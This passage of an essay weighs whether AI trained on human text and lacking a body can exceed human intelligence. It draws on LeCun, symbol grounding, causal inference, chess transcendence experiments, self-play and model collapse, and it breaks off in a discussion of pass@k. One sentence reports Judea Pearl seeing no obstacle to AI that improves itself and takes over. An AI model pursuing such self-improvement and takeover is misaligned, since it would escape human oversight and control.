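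Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave intelligence tests to children and adolescents with the disease and found that their scores were normal on average. These children can see, hear and feel, and they have the usual hormones, so the result is evidence only against the idea that intelligence requires a lot of movement.

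In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), the radical theorists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic perception and action don't involve mental content, meaning thoughts that can be true or false. But even they accept that people who have learned a language have such thoughts. Programming, law and mathematics, the work LLMs do best, all depend on them. So embodied cognition may be right about how people catch balls and still leave open how much a system without a body can do. It gives a reason to expect AI to think differently from people, but it doesn't show whether such an AI could exceed human intelligence.

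### What a child sees in four years

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, bases his argument on information rather than on what the body is made of. He compares the text used to train an LLM with what a child has seen by the age of four.

He gave a well-known version of the comparison in 2024, in the interview that the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. An LLM trained on ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, learns from $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, notes the other factors: two eyes, a million nerve fibres from each, and ten bytes a second along each fibre. The total is

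$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes},$$

or more than fifty times as much as the text.

LeCun has since changed the numbers. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports a version with more text and a much lower data rate for the eyes.

| | 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
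| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text, in terabytes | 20 | 60 to 90 |
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Megabytes per second from the eyes | 20 | 2 |
| Seen by age four, in terabytes | about 1,150 | about 115 |

In the later version, LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes, which eliminates the child's lead of fifty to one. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him giving a rate of only one megabyte a second. The headline of The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* still puts the child ahead, but in the July 2026 talk that the article covers, he said the amounts were about equal.

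The lower rate is probably closer to the truth. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. How much the child learns from those signals is a separate question. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human thought and behaviour run at about ten bits a second. At that rate, four years of waking life come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure.

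The most common objection is that the number of bytes doesn't measure knowledge. LeCun says that most babies learn between about six and ten months of age that all unsupported objects fall. At two megabytes a second and ten waking hours a day, a baby's eyes have sent her brain about 20 terabytes by nine months. The sentence "unsupported objects fall" is about 25 bytes. Text can be this short because other people have already made the observations and discarded everything that didn't matter. But the sentence is useful only to a reader who already knows what objects and falling are, and the baby may have needed most of her 20 terabytes to learn that.

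Much of what a child sees is also repetitive, such as the same bedroom wall. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but, according to Le's notes, thinks this helps, because the method he favours learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its data. It could learn nothing from a stream of random dots, which can't be predicted. A network can learn that a ball keeps its shape while it rolls only because the ball looks much the same in every frame. This is a good answer to the complaint about repetition, but it also means that the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much a learner can get out of them.

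LeCun has supplied the best evidence that the quantity of data is not the main problem. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, completed with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk took this to mean that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours and Musk has "billions of hours of training data". One user answered that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training, and another that self-driving cars already carry paying customers, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). A billion hours is more than 60,000 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If LeCun is right about the cars, they have enough data, and the problem is how they learn from it.

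This is LeCun's present position, which he explains in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his published conversation with James Manyika of Google. An LLM can give a probability to each possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but no one knows how to do the same for all possible next frames of a video. Suppose a ball is about to hit a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A network that has to predict each pixel, and is penalized for the square of its error, does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, which is a faint ball on each side. In LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network turns each scene into an abstract description and another predicts the next description. The description can leave out whatever is unpredictable, such as the path of every droplet when a bottle smashes. The main technical danger is that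 the first network learns to give every scene the same description, which is easy to predict but contains no information about the scene.

LeCun wants to use this method to build what he calls world models. Such a model predicts the state of the world that will follow from its current state and an action, so a system can try out plans before it acts. He said at Brown University (2026) that these models would have to learn from video, audio, scientific measurements and other noisy data that LLM developers tend to ignore. His new company, AMI Labs, has reportedly raised a billion dollars to build them. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

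People who doubt LLMs often quote LeCun, but he does not share Herrmann-Pillath's view of machines. He told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He also says AMI's models can already detect impossible events in a video, an ability they learned from video. If so, a network without a body can pick up some common sense about objects. His argument is strong against training on text alone, which developers of leading models have already stopped doing, but weaker against systems that combine an LLM with video and action.

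### How words connect to things

A system might have plenty of information and still not know what its words refer to. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner would never find out what any of them stood for. Harnad concluded that some symbols must be grounded, meaning connected directly to things in the world through an ability to recognise those things by sight, sound or touch. Other symbols can then be defined using these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise one when she sees it.

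A system may need to connect only a small share of its words directly to the things they refer to. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016) treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the others. A model trained only on text has no such connections, even for that 1%. But if the finding carries over from dictionaries to learning, developers who train a network on captioned pictures could ground a large vocabulary by connecting a small part of it to things the network can recognise.

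Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts to answer A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea, because B said similar things about other inventions. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

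Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two people, so it encounters only the expressions. They conclude that no system trained only on the form of language can learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

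Bender and Koller's bear test is out of date. They gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got nonsense, but current chatbots give sensible advice. The octopus had overheard only two people, who had presumably never discussed bears, whereas an LLM's training data contains survival guides, hunters' stories and instructions for making spears. Bender and Koller can reply that good advice doesn't prove understanding, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) supports them. Descartes thought that only a thinking being could use words appropriately in any situation. Freire and colleagues say that LLMs have broken this link, so their performance has to be kept apart from claims about what lies behind it. But if an LLM can give perfect advice without understanding, the argument no longer shows a limit on what LLMs can do, because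 the advice would help A either way.

Some philosophers doubt that an LLM's words lack meaning. Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community where others could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that an LLM's words may refer in the same way, through their history of use among people. The obvious difference between the two cases is that Putnam could recognise a tree.

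In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words and ideas. Nobody can point to justice or a prime number, yet people understand both terms. A model can in principle learn such relations from text, and Qiu (2025) reports evidence that models do. Models trained only to predict language developed concepts whose structure matched people's judgements and closely followed patterns of activity in the human brain.

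*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a compromise, describing LLMs as borrowing their grounding. The people who wrote the training text had seen and handled the things they wrote about, and their use of words reflects this. On this account, LLMs get round the grounding problem without solving it. They should do well on subjects that people have written about enough, accurately and consistently, and badly on other subjects. This account has the advantage of being testable, most obviously on the features of things that people feel but seldom write about.

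### Ratings of flowers and pasta

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues compared how people and LLMs rate about 4,400 English words on 18 features. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, with 829 and about 3,500 participants. Seven of the features had no direct connection with the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting the word is and how easily people can picture what it stands for. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five concerned movements of the mouth, the rest of the head, the hands and arms, the legs, and the torso.

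The researchers gave almost the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They turned pictures and tables into text and adjusted the wording so that the answers came in the right format. When they asked to what extent the model experienced each word, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked about human beings instead.

People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how well one person's ratings agreed with another's. They counted a model as matching people on a feature unless there was good evidence that it agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. The table shows how many features each model matched people on.

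| Model | Neither sensory nor motor (7) | Sensory (6) | Motor (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The models did worst on movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but better training data would help only if the first one is. Even GPT-4's weaker results were far from random. Its averaged ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

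GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. The researchers used the human ratings to measure how closely each feature is related to vision, from how easily people can picture a thing, which is closely related, to taste, which is hardly related at all. They then checked whether the models trained on images improved most over the text-only models on the most visual features. The relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement for OpenAI's pair and about 26% for Google's. Agreement with the human ratings also improved for touch, although no model had learned from touch. This is probably because people can often see how a surface would feel.

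These results suggest that images help, but they don't isolate the effect, because GPT-4 was also much stronger than GPT-3.5 in other ways. In an extra test, DeepSeek-V3, a model trained on text, did about as well as GPT-4, so there seems to be more than one way to improve. The main models date from 2023, and nobody knows how current ones would do on the same words. The ratings also measure knowledge about people's experience, so a model that gave perfect ratings for smell would still need a sensor to detect a gas leak.

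Newer models still differ from people in other tests. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes two experiments in which 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts. People tend to connect even abstract ideas with sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' associations differed from people's, and the gap was large and consistent. However, the researchers found features related to sensation, internal states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, so these models had some of the information, even if they didn't use it as a person would.

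### What people born blind know about appearance

In 1690 John Locke told the story of a blind man who had thought hard about colours and announced that he understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke wanted to show that words cannot supply an idea that has to come through the senses. But more recent experiments show that people blind from birth know a surprising amount about how things look.

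Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults. The participants ranked animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do well on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. The pattern of mistakes suggested that the blind participants had worked out most of what they knew about appearance from their knowledge of kinds of animals and where they live. For example, if a bat is a furry animal that flies, it probably has skin like a mouse's and a shape like a bird's.

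In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do, and applied these explanations in the same way to objects the researchers had invented. Both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour because of the kind of thing a banana is, and two stop signs to be the same colour because the colour has a purpose. They did not expect two cars to be the same colour.

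Language therefore carries much more than a list of facts, and a listener can use it to reason about things she has never perceived. LLMs probably have the opposite weakness to the blind participants, since they have read thousands of times that bananas are yellow. *The Grounding Gap* also cites work by Abdou and colleagues (2021) in which language models recovered, from text alone, part of the pattern of which colours look alike.

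A child born blind gets none of the 100 terabytes of visual data in LeCun's comparison, but she still learns that dropped things fall and that a toy under a blanket hasn't gone away, so sight is evidently not the only source of common sense. But she has hearing, touch and hands, and everything she learns from language rests on these. Nobody has grown up with language and no senses, so no human case shows what can be learned from text alone.

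### Watching and acting

Bodies also let people act on things. LeCun describes babies of about eight months throwing one toy after another from a high chair. He thinks they are checking that gravity applies to everything, and says a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall. Although a baby who only watched would also see many things fall, acting can settle some questions that no amount of watching can, because different causes can produce exactly the same observations.

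Suppose that the dairy records whether the motor on its bottling line runs hot each morning and whether the line jams. Over 100 mornings the motor runs hot on 50, and the line jams on 40 of those. On the 50 mornings when the motor stays cool, the line jams on only 10. There are at least two possible reasons:

1. The heat causes the jams. A hot motor jams the line 80% of the time and a cool one 20% of the time.
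2. Humidity causes both. Half of all mornings are humid, and humid air makes the motor run hot. It also softens the labels, which jam the line 80% of the time on humid mornings and 20% of the time on dry ones. The heat itself does no harm.

Both produce the same records. A model could study ten million mornings and learn perfectly that a hot motor predicts a jam, and it would still not know which story was true. The manager now fits a fan that keeps the motor cool every day. If heat causes the jams, they fall to 20 in every 100 mornings. If humidity does, the labels go on getting soft, and the rate is

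$$P(\text{jam} \mid do(\text{cool})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5,$$

which is 50 in every 100, just as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(\text{cool})$ for making the motor cool, as opposed to finding it cool. Finding it cool means a 20% chance of a jam in both stories. Making it cool gives different results, and a few weeks with the fan would show which story is right.

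Observation can help find causes. If the manager also noted the humidity, and the motor sometimes ran hot on a dry day, the manager might be able to tell from the records alone which explanation was right. LeCun mentions astronomers, who can't move a planet but can predict very well where it will go. Pearl worked out when observations are enough, and showed that this happens only if the observer adds assumptions about what causes what, which can't come from the same observations.

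Pearl therefore doubts that larger LLMs will reach general intelligence. "You cannot get causation from correlation," he says in an interview quoted by StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, and he doesn't think more data and scale will overcome this limit. New Savanna's *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) repeats one of his examples. When a hospital collects data on how patients respond to a treatment, the LLM learns from what doctors write about the data, which they interpret using their existing picture of how the disease works, and not from the data itself.

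The example can also support an argument against him. Unlike the dairy's records, the text doctors write contains the results of experiments, such as randomized trials, and often states what causes what. An LLM can learn from this text that a drug works, just as a medical student can, without having treated anyone. But both depend on someone else having run the trial, so reading won't answer a new question if nobody has done the experiment, such as fitting the fan.

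An LLM-based agent can now run many such tests itself. A coding agent that suspects a line of causing a crash can change only that line and run the program again. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and so were the moves GPT-6 Astra used to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. A model may even learn how to experiment from passive data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert who first tested which variables affected which and then used the result to reach a goal. In new situations, the agents ran their own tests and discovered causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models did something similar after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. The tasks were simple, with few variables and quick results, and choosing a good experiment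 in a messy laboratory is much harder.

Pearl's objection thus applies to a system that only reads, and he doesn't offer it as a limit on machines in general. In the same interview, he says he sees no computational obstacle to AI that improves itself and takes over. To run an experiment, an agent needs a way to change one thing and measure another, and permission to use it. Hospitals won't let an LLM assign treatments at random, but doctors need approval to do so too. In the dairy, a program with access to the fan's switch and the jam counter could run the test without a body.

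## Whether a system trained on human work can exceed it

Herrmann-Pillath thinks that even an AI system that runs its own experiments would only simulate what people do and so would always lag behind them. His only support for this is the remark that human creativity is unbounded.

Whether a simulation falls short depends on what it simulates. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a calculator that gives 102 for 17 times 6 has found the product, and a chess program that checkmates a grandmaster has won the game. In most tasks that make up general intelligence, the result counts regardless of how the system produced it. Herrmann-Pillath therefore needs a reason to think that the results themselves must be worse, and the usual reason is based on how LLMs learn.

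### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining rewards a network for matching its data, good or bad. Let $q$ be the real probabilities of the next token after some stretch of text, and $p$ the probabilities the network gives. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and the network can't change it. The second term measures how far $p$ is from $q$. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the best possible network reproduces $q$ exactly.

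Suppose a network learns chess from the games of weak players. In a certain position, 60% of them make a sound move and 40% fall into the same trap. If the network gives the two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, its average loss is 0.67. If it gives the sound move 99%, its average loss rises to 1.85. Training would therefore push a network that had become a better player back towards the level of its sources.

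Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data* that reliance on human data limits current models to the highest level of human expertise in each field. They add that if a model did find something new, a test with human answers would probably mark it wrong. The danger is real where the answer key is the only standard, but much smaller where software can check a proof or run a program.

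### The processes behind the text

People wrote most of the training data, but other things helped determine its content. The sea determines the figures in a tide table, and chemistry determines the yields in a chemist's paper. Suppose the data also includes a million games that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, played against itself. A network that could work out Stockfish's moves would predict those games better than one that played like a grandmaster, so training would reward superhuman chess.

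Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Writing the list is easy, because the writer chooses the primes and multiplies them. A network has to factorise each product to predict the primes that follow, and nobody knows how to factorise very large numbers on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

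*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) quotes an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Near the end of a detective novel, somebody names the murderer. The novelist may have picked the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name has to reason from the clues.

They also built a small version of this problem. Their program generated sequences from eight symbols, looking up a table of probabilities to choose each symbol based on the one before. It printed only part of the table in front of each sequence. The networks trained on its output also learned to look up the printed part, but they estimated the missing part by counting which symbols followed which. The program did no such counting, so the networks had learned a method that their source did not use.

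These examples show that the prediction task keeps getting harder beyond the human level, but not how far any real network will get. One reader in the discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* objects that a perfect predictor of the web would have to break encryption, and that nobody has shown that a network of realistic size could come anywhere near perfect prediction. Yudkowsky says in the same discussion that he was only answering people who claim that a network has no reason to learn abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked.

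Another objection is that even if the network had superhuman abilities, it would not use them, because a perfect simulation of an average person performs no better than that person. If a user asks a base model for a proof that no mathematician has found, the most likely continuation is what people usually write after such a request, perhaps a flawed attempt. The training data contains nothing written by a mind far beyond the human range, so the model has no examples of how one would answer.

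Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested a way to test this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would say, or in the predicted words themselves. One could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability depends on imitating human reasoning. LLMs often perform better when they write out intermediate steps, which suggests that the objection has some force.

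The argument applies mainly to base models, because developers train most released models further to favour answers that score well over typical ones. Even a base model isn't limited to what one person could write in one sitting. A team may spend a year on a scientific paper, and hundreds of people may edit an encyclopedia article. A network that predicts such text well can produce a passage of similar quality in seconds, which none of the text's authors could do.

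In the same discussion, a reader relays LeCun's view that errors build up in generated text, much as they do when a machine imitates an expert's movements. The reader cites a chatbot that announced the capture of a queen still on the board, continued as if the queen were gone, and ended up making nonsensical moves. Another reader replies that people also make such slips, but then notice and correct them. Current systems can do this too when they check their work or get outside feedback, as GPT-6 Astra did in its unfamiliar games, so errors need not accumulate as LeCun describes.

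### Averaging out mistakes

Even a model that only imitates can do better than everyone it imitates if their mistakes differ. Suppose three judges each decide 60% of cases correctly and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, it would be right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. But if the judges all make the same errors, the majority vote is right 60% of the time, regardless of the number of judges.

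A language model can hold such a vote without anyone asking it to. After training on weak players' games, it gives the sound move 60% and the trap 40%. If it draws moves at random with these probabilities, it plays like its sources. But its operator can lower a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities don't change. At 0.1, the probability of the sound move rises from 60% to 98%. Close to zero, the model always plays the move it considers most probable, so its choice is in effect the result of a vote among the players.

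In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small networks to predict, character by character, about a billion games from the online chess server Lichess. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Nobody told the networks the rules or showed them a board. Each then played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

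At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from. At a temperature of 1 they had no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues also proved why. If $k$ players contribute equally and player $i$ earns an average reward $R_i$, a network that copies the mixture exactly earns

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \le \max_i R_i,$$

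because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in a few critical positions. This fits the idea that the network mostly avoided blunders, since a weak player can make reasonable moves for most of a game and then lose it with one mistake.

The third network played no better than its sources. Zhang and colleagues think this was because those sources differed less from one another, and they found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated group. A player rated 1000 may often play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 also lacks knowledge of chess that one rated 2000 has. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert. A rating of 1500 is also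 ordinary for an amateur, so the experiment shows that an imitator can beat its sources but gives little evidence about whether it can beat the best people.

In a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to outperform its sources. They invented a world of people, places and other things, gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what the experts wrote.

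Averaging is one of the three. When trained on 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts are wrong about any given fact, so the right answer would not win a majority vote. But it is still the most common answer if about 20 experts give it and the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

Real mistakes are seldom so scattered. A model that learned astronomy from medieval scholars would put the earth at the centre of the universe whatever its sampling temperature. Abreu and colleagues therefore also studied selection, in which the model learns from whoever knows the subject. This works if people write more about what they know than about what they don't, as when lawyers write most of the text about contracts. In these experiments, the model could reach high accuracy even though each expert knew only a small part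 of the whole, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

The third way is to combine knowledge held by different people. At the dairy, a technician may have written that the bottling line jams on humid mornings, and a label manufacturer may have written that a certain glue softens in humid air. A model that has learned both facts could suggest changing the glue, although neither writer knew enough to do so. Abreu and colleagues test this with questions that need one fact from each of two experts. An imitator can produce something new this way, whereas averaging can only recover an answer that some of its sources already gave.

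### Can a closed system add information?

All three methods depend on what people have already written. If a model continues to learn without any more human text, information theory seems to say that it can't gain anything. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the data that people have collected about it, and $Y$ anything that a system computes from $X$, such as synthetic training text. If $Y$ depends on $W$ only through $X$, the data processing inequality says that

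$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing data can lose information about the world but never add any. If a photograph is too blurred to distinguish two number plates, for example, no software can discover from the photograph alone which of them the car had.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply that a closed system can't improve. In 2017, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that received the rules but no human games. It started with random moves. Before each move, a search program used a neural network to look ahead and find better moves than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to choose the moves the search had preferred and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days and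 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. So in Go, imitation did limit how well a system played, and a different training signal removed that limit.

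The rules of Go and the program that learns to play it are both short, yet the trained network contains a great deal of knowledge about how to play. Standard information theory has trouble describing this because, by its measure, training adds almost nothing. The rules already determine the best moves, and a reader with unlimited time could work them all out. The product of two large primes likewise determines both factors, but a person who knows only the product can't use them.

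Finzi and colleagues argue that the mistake is to assume unlimited computing power. They propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which depends on how much computation the learner can do. Take all the programs $P$ that can give probabilities for some data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that makes the following total smallest:

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

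The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure the learner can extract, and the second is the part that remains random to that learner. A page of coin tosses has low epiplexity because a very short program can assign each side a 50% probability, and a longer one does no better. A page that repeats one letter also has low epiplexity. Data with many patterns that take effort to find has higher epiplexity.

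Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a short rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. One rule produced a simple pattern, which the models learned quickly. Another produced rows that looked random, and the models made no progress. A third produced a mixture of disorder and regular structure, and the models kept improving as they trained. The rules are almost equally short and the researchers used the same computing power on each, but only the third produced much that the models could learn.

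These results explain how self-play can work without violating the theorem. Computation turns consequences hidden in the rules into patterns a network can use. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures only how much structure a model extracts, and that structure may be useless for a particular task.

The data processing inequality still limits what a closed system can learn about the world. No amount of computation on the public record could have revealed Herrmann-Pillath's marriage. Computation also could not show the dairy's manager whether heat or humidity jams the line when both explanations predict the same records. A closed system can discover what follows from the information it has, which is most of what mathematicians do, but it needs new observations to learn anything else.

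Self-play also needs a reliable way to judge results. The rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game easily and without error. Even so, a program that learns only from its own games may never encounter some situations. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading program that learned mainly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to blunder, and human experts then learned to use the same strategy.

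### Models trained on their own output

If there is no judge at all, training on self-produced data can make a model worse. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

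If that happens, neither the second model nor any later one learns about the disease. Even if the disease survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in every later one. Common things are much less likely to be lost, so rare ones tend to disappear first.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), they trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

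The experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, often cited as proof that AI-generated text will ruin future models, had an unusual set-up. Each generation's data replaced the data from the one before, and nobody removed bad text. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if developers keep everything. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they worked out the answer for linear regression, a simple statistical method of fitting a straight-line relationship. Let $E$ be the error after training once on real data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after $n$ generations is $nE$. If the new data joins the old, the error is at most

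$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E.$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if each generation's data replaces the last, but at most 1.55 times if the data accumulates. Each new batch is a smaller share of the growing pool, so its errors matter less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

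Keeping the original data prevents collapse, but doesn't by itself make a model better than its sources. The bound assumes that the first dataset remains available and that the total keeps growing. The web does accumulate text, and developers filter it. But if people wrote much less because AI wrote for them, models would have less new human text to learn from and would fall behind as the world changed.

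In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs and Why AGI, ASI and the Singularity Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis* (2026), Hector Zenil treats a model that trains on its own output as a system that changes in steps, and assumes that the share of data from outside falls towards zero. He proves that under this assumption the model degenerates in two ways. It loses variety because each finite sample misses something, and its picture of the truth drifts at random because nothing corrects it. He attributes this to learning a distribution from finite samples, so a different network design wouldn't help. He proposes combining neural networks with methods that search for short programs to explain the data.

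Zenil's proof supports Herrmann-Pillath only if its assumptions describe real systems. A model that learns from successful experiments or from proofs that software has accepted continues to receive a signal from outside its own output, even if it writes all of its training data. AlphaGo Zero improved without any human games because the rules of Go determined the winner. Zenil anticipates part of this reply, arguing that reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker leads to a similar collapse. This problem is serious when the checker is another language model that shares the same mistakes, but much less serious for formal proofs.

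### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Even where answers can be checked reliably, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use abilities the base model already had. If the second view is right, the human work the base model was trained on might still limit what the model can do.

The dispute mostly turns on what happens when a model gets many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

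$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A low score on single attempts can therefore hide an ability that the model rarely shows.

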